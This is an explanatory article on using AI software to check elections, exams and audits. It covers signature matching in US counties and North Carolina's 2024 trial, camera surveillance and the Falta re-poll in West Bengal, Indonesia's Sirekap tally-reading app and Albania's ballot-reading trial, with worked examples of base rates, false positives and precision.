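# Using AI to check elections, exams and audits: who checks the monitor, and can its verdict be contested?

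## What is an AI monitor, and what does it mean to certify something with one?

An AI monitor is software that examines records of a human process, such as an election, an exam or a company's accounts, and reports whether anything looks wrong. The records may be scanned signatures, webcam video or ledger entries. A report that a particular ballot, exam candidate or transaction looks wrong is called a flag. A flag is not yet a finding of wrongdoing, and a person normally reviews the case before any penalty, though how much that person actually decides varies widely between systems.

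"AI" is a broad term here. *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (Juneja, 2024), a guide for election authorities, adopts the OECD's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes linear regression, neural networks and the signature-matching tools that American counties already use. Many monitors combine a trained model, which developers fit to example data, with fixed rules written by people. If someone asks why the software flagged them, an official can read out a rule but can't give a comparable account of how a neural network got from input to output.

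Election offices, exam boards and audit firms all use such software. For the April 2026 election in the Indian state of West Bengal, officials planned to run live camera footage through software that alerts staff to suspicious gatherings near polling stations, according to *EC makes arrangements for strict surveillance at every polling station* (2026), a report by India's state broadcaster, News On AIR. Exam boards use webcam software that flags when a candidate keeps looking away from the screen or a second face appears in the room. Audit firms use software that picks out unusual entries in a client's ledger for an accountant to examine.

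The most obvious reason to buy a monitor is the volume of work. Forecasters expected about 80 million Americans to vote by mail in November 2020, nearly double the 2016 number, according to *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (Bloomgarden, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how the states check signatures. Miami-Dade County in Florida hires 30 to 100 temporary workers to check them. In a 2020 article on signature-matching software, Reuters reported that at least seven counties had adopted it that year, mostly to keep staff apart during the pandemic. Supporters of the software said it saved time and let people concentrate on the doubtful signatures.

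Another attraction of AI monitors is consistency. In Florida, a forensic specialist trains Miami-Dade County's signature checkers, who must pass a test, while officials in small Wakulla County have no such training and just look for similarities. The same signature could well pass in one county and fail in the other. AI monitors also appeal to institutions that distrust the people who run the process. Before the West Bengal vote, the Election Commission of India reshuffled senior officials and police officers and put presiding officers, who run the individual polling stations, on high alert, NDTV reported. Cameras let headquarters watch them. Human checking can itself be disputed. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where a new procedure has workers from both parties review signatures, county supervisor Thomas Galvin called the rejection rate in the November 2025 local election "huge" by past standards,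 according to PBS.

### One mailed ballot, from scan to appeal

Every American state requires a mail voter to sign the return envelope, and in 2020 at least 31 states compared that signature with one on file. A machine at the county office scans the envelope. The signature on file may come from the voter's registration form, which may be many years old, from a driving licence, or from an electronic signature given on an earlier visit to a polling station. Some offices hold several samples for each voter and others only one. The voter supplies the signature on the envelope, while the authorities control the samples on file, the scanner and the layout of the envelope. Parascript, which sells matching software, told Reuters that the approval rate in Adams County, Colorado, jumped when the county put a box around the signature on its envelopes.

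The vendor's software turns the two images into a score. In San Bernardino County, California, the score is a percentage, and a higher one means a closer match. The county's Registrar of Voters explains that the clarity of the image also affects the score. A score of 45 per cent is therefore a point on the vendor's scale, not a 45 per cent probability that the voter signed.

A threshold turns the score into a flag. The San Bernardino registrar sets it at 45 per cent. If a signature scores at or above that figure, the county counts the ballot without further review; otherwise the envelope goes to trained staff. Signature software flags low scores because it measures resemblance, whereas a monitor that measures suspicion flags high ones. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, and in Washington State it belongs to the secretary of state. Under Washington Regulations' *Examination of signature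 verification system*, the secretary prescribes the confidence level and must approve the software before any county buys or uses it.

San Bernardino's staff then compare the flagged signature with several samples on file, and if one matches well enough, the ballot counts. Elsewhere, a supervisor or a canvassing board, the local panel that oversees the count, may make the final decision on a mismatch. The software usually cannot reject a signature. The elections director of Arapahoe County, Colorado, told The Colorado Sun in 2020 that the county's machine only accepts signatures and never rejects them. A study of 33 California counties, cited by Bloomgarden and colleagues, found that nine used matching software and none let it settle a mismatch.

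In October 2020, 28 states let voters whose signatures failed review "cure" the mismatch by confirming that the signature was theirs. In Arizona, voters can do this online with a photo of a driving licence or state identity card and an electronic signature, according to the Arizona Secretary of State. Much depends on the deadline. Arizona gave voters five business days after election day, whereas Montana's deadline was election day, so a ballot that arrived that day had no remedy. Texas officials could reject a ballot and tell the voter as late as ten days after the election, too late to cure the mismatch. A federal court ordered Texas to notify voters and let them cure mismatches, or to stop comparing signatures, but an appeals court suspended the order on 19 October 2020, about two weeks before the vote.

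In the 2018 midterm elections, officials rejected about 64,000 mail ballots because they judged that the signatures did not match. That figure does not measure how many of the envelopes were signed by someone other than the voter.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

For every envelope there is a fact about who signed it and an output from the software, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Someone else signed | The voter signed |
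|---|---|---|
| **Software flags the envelope** | Correct flag | False alarm |
| **Software accepts the envelope** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The base rate is the share of all envelopes that someone other than the voter signed. For mailed ballots it is probably tiny, since Bloomgarden and colleagues report isolated cases of fraud and no evidence of a widespread problem. Sensitivity is the share of forged envelopes that the software flags. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine envelopes that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged envelopes that are forged. It depends on the base rate as well as on the software, so the same program can have high precision in one place and low precision in another.

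Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If San Bernardino raised its threshold from 45 to 70 per cent, the software would refer more envelopes to staff. That would probably catch more forgeries, but it would also delay more ballots that voters had signed themselves. No setting avoids both errors unless the scores of forged and genuine signatures never overlap.

Juneja warns that signature-matching software may judge only 74.3 per cent of cases correctly, but that figure comes from a 2015 study and is a poor guide to current software. Even an up-to-date accuracy figure would not show whether the mistakes were accepted forgeries or wrongly flagged voters. Where forgery is very rare, a program that accepted every envelope would be almost 100 per cent accurate without detecting any forgeries.

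Sensitivity is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because somebody has to find out the truth about envelopes that raised no suspicion. Under Washington Regulations' *Signature verification system acceptance testing*, counties in Washington State must test that the software does not accept signatures their own trained staff would refuse. This test would not catch a forgery good enough to fool both the software and the staff. Reuters found only one official who could name a signature accepted in error, a case in Oregon where software had accepted the word "deceased" as the signature of a voter called Denise. There may be only one known error because the software is very good, or because few people recheck the envelopes it passes, although a Colorado official said that his county's system had never failed an audit in five elections.

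### Pointing, deciding and vouching

A monitor can flag cases for staff to review, it can decide cases, or officials can treat a lack of flags as proof that all is well. One program may be used in all three ways. San Bernardino's software flags low-scoring envelopes for staff. It in effect decides the case when an envelope scores 45 per cent or more, because the county then counts the ballot with no further check. An official would be using the software to vouch for the whole election if they cited the lack of flags as proof that no forged ballots got through.

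The effect of an error depends on the monitor's job. When a monitor only points to cases for staff to check, a false alarm wastes their time, and a miss leaves things as they would have been without the software, provided that staff keep up their other checks. When it decides, its mistakes directly affect people or the result. Vouching requires more, because the claim covers every case the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor catches nine rigged polling stations in ten, and 20 have been rigged. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. The statement "every station without a flag was clean" would then be false roughly seven times in eight. Officials can also investigate flags one at a time, but they have to search for misses among the cases that nobody suspects.

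The West Bengal election cameras show how flagging problems can turn into certifying. The state had 80,650 polling stations, about 200,000 web cameras and a central control room where 200 officials called "micro-observers" watched the screens, according to Telecomlive's *AI-powered control room with 90 screens* (2026). The Statesman's *ECI plans AI-backed surveillance grid for Bengal polls* described the planned alerts. The software would draw a box around each person on camera and count them. If a station should hold ten people and the count reached eleven, the feed would turn red. A voter who stood at the voting machine for longer than about two minutes would also set off an alert. The design thus appears to combine a trained model that detects people with fixed rules about numbers and time.

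On paper this was a pointing system. After an alert, micro-observers were to verify the footage and inform the responsible officer, according to The Mainstream's *AI surveillance system to strengthen polling booth monitoring in Bengal*. A voter who is slow at the machine may be old or confused, and a person can see that. But the central room could show only about 500 stations at once, according to Millennium Post's *Control room with about 90 screens to monitor 500 booths*. That was roughly one per cent of the stations open on a polling day, since the state voted in two phases. District offices also had control rooms, and observers rotated the feeds. Still, most of the time, the central staff had only the absence of an alert to go on for most stations.

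Falta, one of the state's 294 constituencies, voted on 29 April. The Election Commission later found that people had tampered with voting machines at 60 of Falta's 285 stations, as The Pioneer's *Missing footage, EVM fiddling forced Falta re-polls, says ECI* reported. They had stuck black tape over buttons to block votes and marked buttons with perfume to identify who had voted for a particular candidate. For most stations the video was missing or intermittent. Some storage chips were empty and others held footage from an unrelated election, according to NDTV's *EVMs Taped To Block Votes, Scent Smeared To Find Voters*, and there were systematic gaps during the busiest hours. The software cannot flag anything when a camera provides no picture. The Commission had foreseen part of this problem and planned to allow a fresh vote wherever somebody switched a camera off. The reported findings rest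 on complaints, observers' reports and a later look at the footage, with no mention of an alert from the software. By one o'clock 58 per cent of the votes were already in, and the complaints arrived between 1.15 and 4.10 that afternoon.

### What a certificate has to achieve

Certification is an official statement that a process was carried out properly and that people may rely on its result. In Falta, the returning officer, who runs the election in a constituency, issued something close to a certification on 30 April. The officer reported that the alleged tape and scent had not interfered with a "free, secret and peaceful poll", and cited officers' diaries and forms. On 1 May the district election officer and a special observer rejected the report as untruthful, partly because the returning officer had not examined the video. Prabal's *Bengal elections* gives this chronology in the National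 Herald, a newspaper with ties to the Congress party.

A certified election result must be correct, meaning that the declared winner is the person the voters chose. There must also be evidence that lets somebody else establish this, and Falta shows that this is a separate requirement. Before any votes were counted there, the Commission concluded that tampering had made it impossible to determine what the voters wanted, and it ordered fresh polling at all 285 stations, as News On AIR reported in *EC orders repolling across 285 polling stations at Falta Assembly constituency* (2026). The machines may have held an honest majority, but nobody could demonstrate it.

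Enough of the losers also have to accept the result. *Signed, Sealed, Counted*, an experimental study of signature checking, starts from the premise that citizens are more likely to support results when they trust the process. An exam board needs the same acceptance from candidates who failed, and an auditor who signs an opinion on a company's accounts needs it from investors who lost money. An AI monitor can help by giving officials a record to show, but it can also raise the standard by which people judge them. Kunal Ghosh, a spokesperson for the Trinamool Congress party, pointed out that every station in Falta had been under camera surveillance from the control room, and asked why the Commission had failed to detect the rigging on the day.

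## Why can an accurate monitor still accuse mostly innocent people?

Most people who sit an exam don't cheat, and almost everyone who posts a ballot has signed the envelope themselves. A monitor therefore examines far more innocent cases than guilty ones. Even if it flags only a small share of the innocent people, they can outnumber the guilty people it catches.

The size of the effect follows from simple counting. Let N be the number of cases and p the base rate, so that N·p cases involve wrongdoing and N·(1 − p) do not. A monitor with sensitivity s flags s·N·p of the guilty cases. If its false-positive rate is f, it also flags f·N·(1 − p) of the innocent ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

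precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. When wrongdoing is rare, p is close to 0, so multiplying even a very high sensitivity by p gives a small number, while multiplying the false-positive rate by 1 − p barely reduces it.

### Ten thousand exam candidates

Suppose 10,000 people sit an exam and 1 per cent of them cheat. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest candidates. These figures are invented for illustration.

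| | Cheated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged candidates, 90 cheated, so the monitor's precision is about 15 per cent. The other 85 per cent of those flagged are honest. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the monitor as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 candidates correctly. A flag raises the chance that a given candidate cheated from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, which is a good reason to watch the video but does not justify cancelling the result.

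Catching more cheats would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all 100, precision would rise only to 17 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision with 90 correct flags, it could wrongly flag only ten of the 9,900 honest candidates. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, one-fiftieth of the rate assumed here.

The base rate matters just as much. If 20 per cent of the candidates cheated, the same monitor would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, a precision of 82 per cent. A vendor that tests its product on volunteers, and tells many of them to cheat, can therefore report an accurate precision figure, but precision will be much lower in a real exam, where fewer people cheat.

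Repeated monitoring increases the number of people who are flagged at least once. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, an honest candidate has a 95 per cent chance of finishing one exam unflagged. The chance of finishing ten exams unflagged is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent. So about four in ten honest candidates would be flagged at least once over ten exams.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may well be wrong. A candidate who looks away from the screen to think will probably do it in every exam. In the extreme case, the monitor flags the same 5 per cent of honest people all ten times and never flags the rest. The total number of false flags is the same, but an exam board should interpret a second flag very differently. If errors were independent and the same people cheated each time, flags in two exams would put the chance of cheating at about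 77 per cent. If the second flag merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 15 per cent.

### Where to set the threshold

An exam board can set the software to flag only stronger signs of cheating. Suppose this stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent but lowers sensitivity from 90 to 60 per cent. The monitor now produces 60 correct flags and about 50 false ones. The share of flags that are correct rises to 55 per cent, but the monitor misses 40 cheats instead of ten. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the people it flags.

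Election offices in Colorado made very different choices with the same vendor's signature-checking software. In 2020 Reuters found that it approved about 20 per cent of signatures in Denver, 40 per cent in Douglas County and 50 per cent in Larimer County. Because nearly every envelope is genuine, the share the software does not approve roughly equals its false-positive rate, which was therefore around 80 per cent in Denver and 50 per cent in Larimer. Those rates would be unacceptable in a system that punished people, but here the only consequence of a flag was that staff looked at the envelope.

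Denver's elections director, Jocelyn Bucaro, thought other counties ran the software too permissively and risked letting in illegitimate votes. Larimer's clerk, Angela Myers, said the work was so laborious that it needed considerable automation. Both positions make sense, because there is no common measure for weighing a missed illegitimate vote against an hour of staff time. The threshold does not explain the whole difference between the counties. The vendor, Parascript, pointed to envelope design, scanners and the signatures on file, and Larimer's approval rate fell when more of those signatures came from fuzzy motor-vehicle records.

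### Who gets the false flags

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 exam candidates belong to a group whose honest members the monitor flags 15 per cent of the time, perhaps because a disability affects how they move. For honest candidates among the other 8,000, the rate is 2.5 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, with 495 false flags in total, but 297 of those flags are now for members of a group that makes up a fifth of the candidates.

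If both groups cheat equally often, about 6 per cent of flags in the smaller group are correct, compared with 27 per cent in the larger one. Over ten exams, again assuming independent errors, an honest member of the smaller group has an 80 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 22 per cent for an honest member of the larger group. A reviewer who noticed how often the smaller group was flagged might wrongly conclude that its members cheat more.

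There are good reasons to expect such differences in signature checks. Linton Mohammed, a forensic document examiner, said that people who are young, old, ill or disabled, or whose first language is not English, have more variable signatures. He was giving evidence for the League of Women Voters of Ohio's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020), part of a lawsuit over the state's signature checks. According to ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, journalists and researchers have also found that signature checks reject a disproportionate number of ballots from voters of colour and new voters. Those findings cover signature matching in general, much of which is done by eye. Election officials told Reuters in 2020 that they had not analysed whether the software's results differed between demographic groups.

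### North Carolina's trial

North Carolina has counted how often signature-checking software flags real mail ballots. The state's mail voters already need two witnesses and a copy of a photo ID. In 2023 Republican state senators proposed checking signatures with software statewide, then accepted a Democratic proposal for a limited trial, according to Route Fifty's *State elections board debates using race as a criterion* (2024). The legislature passed the measure over the governor's veto. Ten of the state's 100 counties took part, from Durham, the most populous of the ten, to small rural counties such as Jones and Pamlico.

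The trial covered mail ballots from the 2024 primary election and ran late. The law required a report to the legislature by 1 May, but in April the public radio station WUNC (2024) reported that the State Board of Elections was having trouble finding suitable software. The scanners arrived in June. Durham's election board scheduled its review of the flagged signatures for 9 July, according to The 9th Street Journal's *Elections board meeting to focus on verifying absentee ballots* (2024). The late start did not delay any votes, because the trial was for evaluation only and a flag could not stop a ballot from counting.

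Karen Brinson Bell, the State Board's executive director, set out the procedure in *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (2024). The software compared the signature on each envelope with one in the state's voter database, usually the most recent. The State Board set a single match threshold for all ten counties, so local settings could not make the counties differ, as they had in Colorado. If the software found a match, nobody checked the signature further.

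If it did not, the county's election board compared the envelope with the voter's other signatures on file and voted on it in a public meeting. Members had to presume that the voter had signed and consider innocent explanations, including age, illness, haste and a poor electronic image. They could reject a signature only if they found beyond a reasonable doubt that it differed in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects" from every signature on file, with no reasonable explanation.

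Carolina Public Press, a non-profit news organisation, reported the results.

| | Ballots checked | Flagged by the software | Still a mismatch after manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten counties | 2,235 | 239 | 6 |
| Rowan County | 308 | 24 | 1 |

The software flagged 239 ballots, nearly 11 per cent of the total, and the county boards cleared 233 of them. If the boards made no mistakes and the remaining six were all forged, the software's precision, the share of flagged ballots that were forged, was 2.5 per cent. Its false-positive rate, the share of genuine ballots it flagged, was 10.5 per cent if all six were forged and 10.7 per cent if none were.

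The boards may have been lenient enough to accept a few real forgeries. But for even half of the flags to be correct, someone else would have to have signed for the voter on about 120 of the 2,235 envelopes, or more than one in twenty. That seems unlikely in a state that also asks for two witnesses and a photo identity document.

In Rowan County, the voters whose ballots needed a second look had an average age of 67. Sharon Main, the county's elections director, said their handwriting still resembled the signatures on file but had become "shakier or more sideways". The average alone is weak evidence, since mail voters may be older than other voters anyway. But together with Main's description, it fits what Mohammed said about older people's signatures.

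Many of the other errors came from the images. Most registration signatures in North Carolina come from motor-vehicle offices, where people sign with a stylus on an electronic pad. Brinson Bell warned that these images can look pixelated and may lack part of the signature. Voters who request a ballot online sign with a mouse or a finger. The software had to compare these signatures with ink on paper. It also rejected valid signatures because voters had written outside a small box on the envelope, and the machines had trouble reading the envelopes' barcodes.

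The trial cost more than $450,000, mostly for equipment, and the counties spent another $8,000. That is roughly $200 per ballot, although a permanent system would spread the cost of the machines over many elections. Durham needed 80 hours of staff time, while Bertie and Cherokee counties needed an hour or two. Bertie had one ballot to review, and its director welcomed the head start. Jay DeLancy of the Voter Integrity Project, who had urged lawmakers to fund signature software in 2018, changed his mind after reading the results. He still liked the idea but said "it's just not going to work" in elections.

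### Six mismatches are not six forgeries

A county board that rejected a signature had decided only that it looked different from the ones on file, without finding out who signed. A voter may have had a stroke since last signing, or a married couple may have signed each other's envelopes by mistake. Asking the voter is the obvious way to find out, but the trial had no procedure for that. Brinson Bell only asked the counties to suggest how voters might correct a mismatch in future.

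Manual review is fallible too. Mohammed cited a study in which lay people rejected more than 26 per cent of genuine signatures, over 3.5 times the error rate of trained examiners. Election officials evidently reject far fewer. Ohio counted well over a million mail ballots in 2016 and rejected 324 for mismatched signatures. Officials who presume that the voter signed will make fewer false accusations, but they will also let more forgeries through. North Carolina's boards worked under a particularly generous rule, so most of their errors were probably missed forgeries.

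The trial also did not establish the software's sensitivity. The software accepted 1,996 signatures, and the procedure did not include checking any of them by hand. Colorado law requires staff to recheck at least 2 per cent of the signatures that the software approves. But a good forgery can fool staff too, so the State Board could have measured sensitivity properly only by adding envelopes whose true signers it knew, including some skilled forgeries.

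The same base-rate problem arises when people do all the checking without software. Alex Street, a political scientist who also gave evidence for the League, estimated that Ohio's officials wrongly rejected 32 valid ballots for every invalid one they correctly stopped, a precision of 3 per cent. At that ratio, about seven of the 225 ballots that Ohio rejected for mismatched signatures in the 2018 general election would have been invalid, and the other 218 valid. Street inferred the ratio from a high rate of human error and a very low rate of fraud, not from tracing rejected ballots back to their signers.

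The court did not decide whether the estimate was right. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Opinion and Order* (2020), Judge Michael Watson denied the League's request for an injunction. He called the signature rules a moderate burden, partly because voters could also vote in person, and left the state's motion to exclude the League's experts largely unresolved.

The number of ballots a signature check rejects doesn't show its precision, which is the share of those rejections that are correct. States that defend signature checks tend to stress how few ballots the checks reject. The Kansas Secretary of State's *Secretary's memorandum in support of motion for summary judgment* (2025) counts 130 mail ballots rejected for mismatches statewide at the 2022 general election. That small number is a fair answer to claims of mass disenfranchisement, but all 130 voters could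 have signed their own envelopes.

A change in the number of rejections is just as hard to interpret. In November 2026, supervisors in Maricopa County, Arizona, questioned their signature checks after officials rejected a larger share of mail ballots than in 2022 (Beck, 2026, *Why more Maricopa County mail ballots were rejected compared to 2022*). More forgeries, stricter checking or a batch of poor scans could each cause such a rise.

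### How accurate is the software now?

In *How ASV Supports VBM* (2020), a paper promoting automated signature checks, Parascript argues that human reviewers tire and become less accurate with each hour of repetitive work. Reuters reported that a worker checks two or three signatures a minute, while Parascript's software can process 1,000. The software runs seven algorithms over each scan to compare strokes, spacing and other features. On its product page, *SignatureXpert.AI*, the company claims the industry's highest accuracy and says the software can recognise a voter's signature despite considerable natural variation. Judging those claims requires the software's false-positive rate and sensitivity, measured on envelopes from a real election.

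Researchers publish error rates but usually measure them under other conditions. *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* (2026) uses the field's standard measures. The false acceptance rate is the share of forgeries that the program accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine signatures that it refuses, which is the false-positive rate in the formula above. Researchers often summarize a program's performance by its equal error rate, the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

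An equal error rate makes it easy to rank programs but is a poor guide for an election office. Suppose a program has an equal error rate of 2 per cent and one envelope in 10,000 is forged. Among a million envelopes, the program would catch 98 of the 100 forgeries but also flag almost 20,000 genuine voters, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

Test collections also contain a far higher proportion of forgeries than a county's mail. The 2026 study pairs each person's genuine signatures with one another and with forgeries of them. With 20 of each, there are 190 genuine pairs and 400 forged ones, so about two-thirds of the comparisons involve a forgery. The test images are also better. *Signature Forgery Detection* (2025) describes CEDAR, a collection researchers often use for such tests, as high-quality scans, while North Carolina's software had to work with stylus marks from motor-vehicle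 offices. But the test collections include skilled forgeries by people who had studied the real signature, so they test sensitivity much better than anything North Carolina tried.

A newer or better-tuned program might well do better than the one in the 2024 North Carolina trial, which tested only one setting. David Gerber, a senior vice president at Parascript, told ProPublica in 2026 that the technology was good enough to "make your head explode". He still advised election offices to have trained specialists ready to review about 10 per cent of cases. Mohammed doubted that AI could do the job at all, because signatures vary in a way that fingerprints and DNA do not.

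The quality of the records limits how well any program can do, though the software may be improving faster than that doubt assumes. Max Palmer, a political scientist at Boston University, made this point about the FBI's interest in using AI to match signatures from 2020. He said the material had a lot of noise and perhaps not enough information to do better. If a county has only one blurred signature from 15 years ago, a better algorithm cannot work out from it how the voter signs today.

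More sample signatures would help. Banks typically compare several, and the National Vote at Home Institute, which promotes postal voting, recommends that election offices do the same, according to County News, a newspaper for American county governments. In 2024 Washington State's legislature allowed counties to test other ways of confirming a voter's identity, as Cavecche (2025) describes in *Alternatives to signature verification*. These also have drawbacks, because voters forget the answers to security questions and a county must find a safe way to send out a PIN.

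## What happened when software read ballots and tally sheets?

Some election software reads votes rather than checking the signatures of the people who cast them. It reads either the ballots or the tally sheets on which polling staff record their count. It can monitor a count by producing a second set of totals to compare with the human ones. If the totals differ, somebody may have tampered with the count, or the software may have misread the paper. Indonesia used such software nationwide in 2024, and Albania tried it in one municipality in 2025.

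### Indonesia's photographed tally sheets

Indonesians vote on paper, and staff at each polling station count the ballots by hand. Officials then add up the results level by level, from district to national. This takes weeks, and the wait has often led to accusations of rigging and sometimes to violence (Anindya, 2024, *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election*). The election of 14 February 2024 involved about 204 million voters, more than 820,000 polling stations and over 20,000 seats, including the presidency.

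The General Elections Commission wanted to show people the results sooner. In the 2019 election, staff copied each large tally sheet onto smaller forms and sent them to a regional office for scanning, and officials typed in the votes. In 2024, polling staff instead photographed the large sheet with a phone app called Sirekap. The app read the handwritten digits using optical character recognition, a trained model that turns images of writing into text. The commission then published the photographs and the totals on its website.

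Polling staff noticed mistakes within hours. At one station in West Java, the website gave Prabowo Subianto, who went on to win the presidency, nearly 900 more votes than the 62 he had received. One wrong digit in the hundreds column could cause an error of about that size.

A fixed rule could have caught it. The average station served about 250 voters, so a total in the high hundreds was a clear sign of a misreading. But Ted Hilbert, who heads the constitutional rights group YAKIN, said the app lacked basic safeguards, such as rejecting totals larger than the number of registered voters. The Jakarta Post's *New vote counting platform criticized over data errors* (2024) describes stations where the website showed more votes than registered voters. A limit on totals would still miss smaller errors, such as 62 read as 82.

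Polling staff had the original tally sheet but couldn't correct a wrong figure themselves. They could only report it and wait for the commission's regional or municipal office to change it, according to Jakarta Globe's *Technical issues cause discrepancies in vote counting machine data* (2024). One official told Anindya that the app wasn't ready when staff were trained, so they read a document and never practised.

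### Why the software misread the sheets

The commission's expert witness, Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, later explained the errors to Indonesia's Constitutional Court, which hears disputes over presidential elections. The court's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024) summarises his evidence. One cause was variation in handwriting, since hundreds of thousands of people had filled in the sheets, and some write a 4 with an open top while others close it. Another was photo quality, since staff used their own phones and some pictures came out dark or yellowish. Folds in the paper also caused errors.

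The developers had trained the model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on samples they collected themselves. Marsudi said that character recognition was 99 per cent accurate in theory but at most 93 per cent accurate in practice.

It is unclear how many sheets the software misread. On 19 February the commission reported errors at 1,223 of the 586,646 stations that had sent in presidential results, or about 0.2 per cent. For the legislative election, held on the same day as the presidential vote, Jakarta Globe reports 4,167 stations, while Anindya reports an official figure of "more than 1,500".

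Marsudi's evidence implies a much larger number. If the software misread 7 per cent of the presidential sheets, errors would have affected about 41,000 of those 586,646 stations. If he meant 7 per cent of digits, even more sheets would contain errors. With three presidential candidates, a sheet with a three-digit total for each has nine digits, and the software would read all nine correctly about 52 per cent of the time (0.93 to the power of 9).

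The commission had probably counted only the errors it knew about. Kawal Pemilu, a volunteer group that has monitored Indonesian counts since 2014, documented 7,681 discrepancies between the website and the polling stations' figures, about six times the commission's presidential figure. Volunteers can also miss errors. The commission could have estimated the true rate by checking the software's readings of a few thousand randomly chosen sheets by hand.

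Adhy Aman of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on elections, argued that poor testing and training cause more failures than inaccurate software. He said character recognition is usually "far above 95%" accurate. Indonesia's experience supports him on testing and training, but even high accuracy leaves many errors in a country this size. If the software misread only one sheet in a hundred, more than 8,000 polling stations would have a wrong total.

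### From misreadings to claims of fraud

Innocent misreadings can easily look like fraud. A misreading can take at most 62 votes from a candidate who has 62, but it can add several hundred if the software reads an extra digit in front of the number. Random errors therefore tend to inflate small totals, and people who see more votes than voters on the website may well suspect that somebody added votes.

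On 17 February the Elections Supervisory Agency, a separate public body, asked the commission to stop publishing Sirekap's count until it could ensure the data were accurate. The commission told officials to pause tabulation with the app while it reconciled the figures with the paper forms, but some district staff in Palu, in Central Sulawesi, were still using the app on 21 February.

The suspicion soon spread beyond the presidential race. The Indonesian Solidarity Party, a small party, gained more than 230,000 votes in three days on Sirekap, according to *KPU credibility crumbles amid vote count fiasco* (Suhenda, 2024). The jump could have come from tampering, misread sheets or a batch of late uploads. On 5 March the commission took down the chart of preliminary totals, which angered politicians and civil society groups. Fewer than 80 per cent of stations had uploaded their data by then,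 and the official result was not due until 20 March.

Both losing presidential candidates went to court, and Sirekap was central to their cases. Hairul Anas Suaidi, a witness for one of them, had written a program that repeatedly copied the totals from the commission's website and checked whether they added up. In the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Ganjar-Mahfud Witnesses Reveal Vote Inflation on Sirekap* (2024), he describes discrepancies involving 23 to 28 million votes, while the candidates' shares stayed fairly stable. He suspected that someone had turned invalid votes into valid ones. The court's deputy chief justice had him open archived copies of the website during the hearing and asked the commission to account for two million votes Suaidi had flagged.

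Stable vote shares are weak evidence of fraud. Once a count includes tens of millions of votes, a new batch rarely changes the percentages much, and misreadings that affect all candidates alike would not change them either. Hairul's program could show that the website's figures were inconsistent, but people needed the paper sheets to find out why.

On 22 April 2024 the court rejected both cases. It found no evidence of fraud but said the commission should improve Sirekap and have an independent body audit it before using it again. Anindya notes that the errors would not have changed the outcome because Prabowo had won by a landslide.

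### What the manual count protected

Only the manual count has legal force, so a wrong total on Sirekap's website could not by itself give anyone a seat. Marsudi told the court that the result would have been the same if the app had never existed.

This protection depended on officials checking the paper. Andre Putra Hermawan, the commission's head of information technology, testified that Sirekap also supplied the initial data for the level-by-level count. If a district official had copied a misread figure from the app without looking at the sheet, the error could have entered the legal result. Party witnesses and election supervisors attend the counting meetings partly to catch such mistakes. Witnesses who object can refuse to sign the minutes and must put their reasons in writing.

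Manual counting did not protect the commission's reputation. For about five weeks, voters could see mistakes on an official website but had no final result to compare it with. A manual count also does not prevent fraud by the people doing the counting. If polling staff write a false total on the sheet, even software that reads perfectly will copy it.

A group of voters led by Almizan Ulfa later asked Indonesia's Constitutional Court to strike down the rules on manual tallying. They argued that the rules made large-scale rigging possible and that Sirekap could do the job instead. The court dismissed their petition on 29 September 2025, according to its *Summary of Decision for Case Number 141/PUU-XXIII/2025* (2025). It held that a manual count with electronic help was safer than an electronic count alone, which was probably more vulnerable. Where Sirekap and the paper form differ, officials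 must use the paper form.

The ruling settles which record prevails when the records differ, but somebody still has to notice the difference. The commission planned to use Sirekap again in the regional elections of late 2024. Idham Holik, a commission member, said the court's 2024 ruling would guide improvements, but he gave no details. YAKIN filed several freedom of information lawsuits to obtain the app's source code and an audit.

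### Albania's trial in Tepelenë

Albania tested its software before giving it an official role. The country's electoral code requires a trial in 3 per cent of a district's polling stations before the Central Election Commission can fully deploy a new voting technology. The commission must also hold a hearing open to parties, journalists and citizens. The trial took place in Tepelenë, one of five municipalities that held mayoral elections on 9 November 2025.

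Staff held each ballot up to a camera, and the software read the vote from the image and added it to its tally. Other staff counted the same ballots by hand, and only their count was official. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* reports that the software worked well at first but began to make two kinds of error as the night went on.

The program sometimes counted a vote twice when staff held up the ballot too briefly, which happened more often as they grew tired. The commission solved this by assigning people to check that the counters held up each ballot long enough. The program also failed to register some valid ballots with small irregularities, such as an oversized tick, that a human counter would have accepted. It appears to have combined image recognition with rigid rules about what a valid ballot looks like.

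Missed ballots became more common as markings wore off, but International IDEA's two accounts of the trial disagree about which markings. One says that handling made the marks on the ballots faint. The other, the Mechanics of Democracy Lab's *Country Profile*, which International IDEA wrote for a project at Arizona State University, says that the software relied on lines on the counting tables and that handling wore these lines away. Worn table lines would have left the ballots intact for a recount, whereas fading of the voters' own marks would have made a recount by hand less reliable too.

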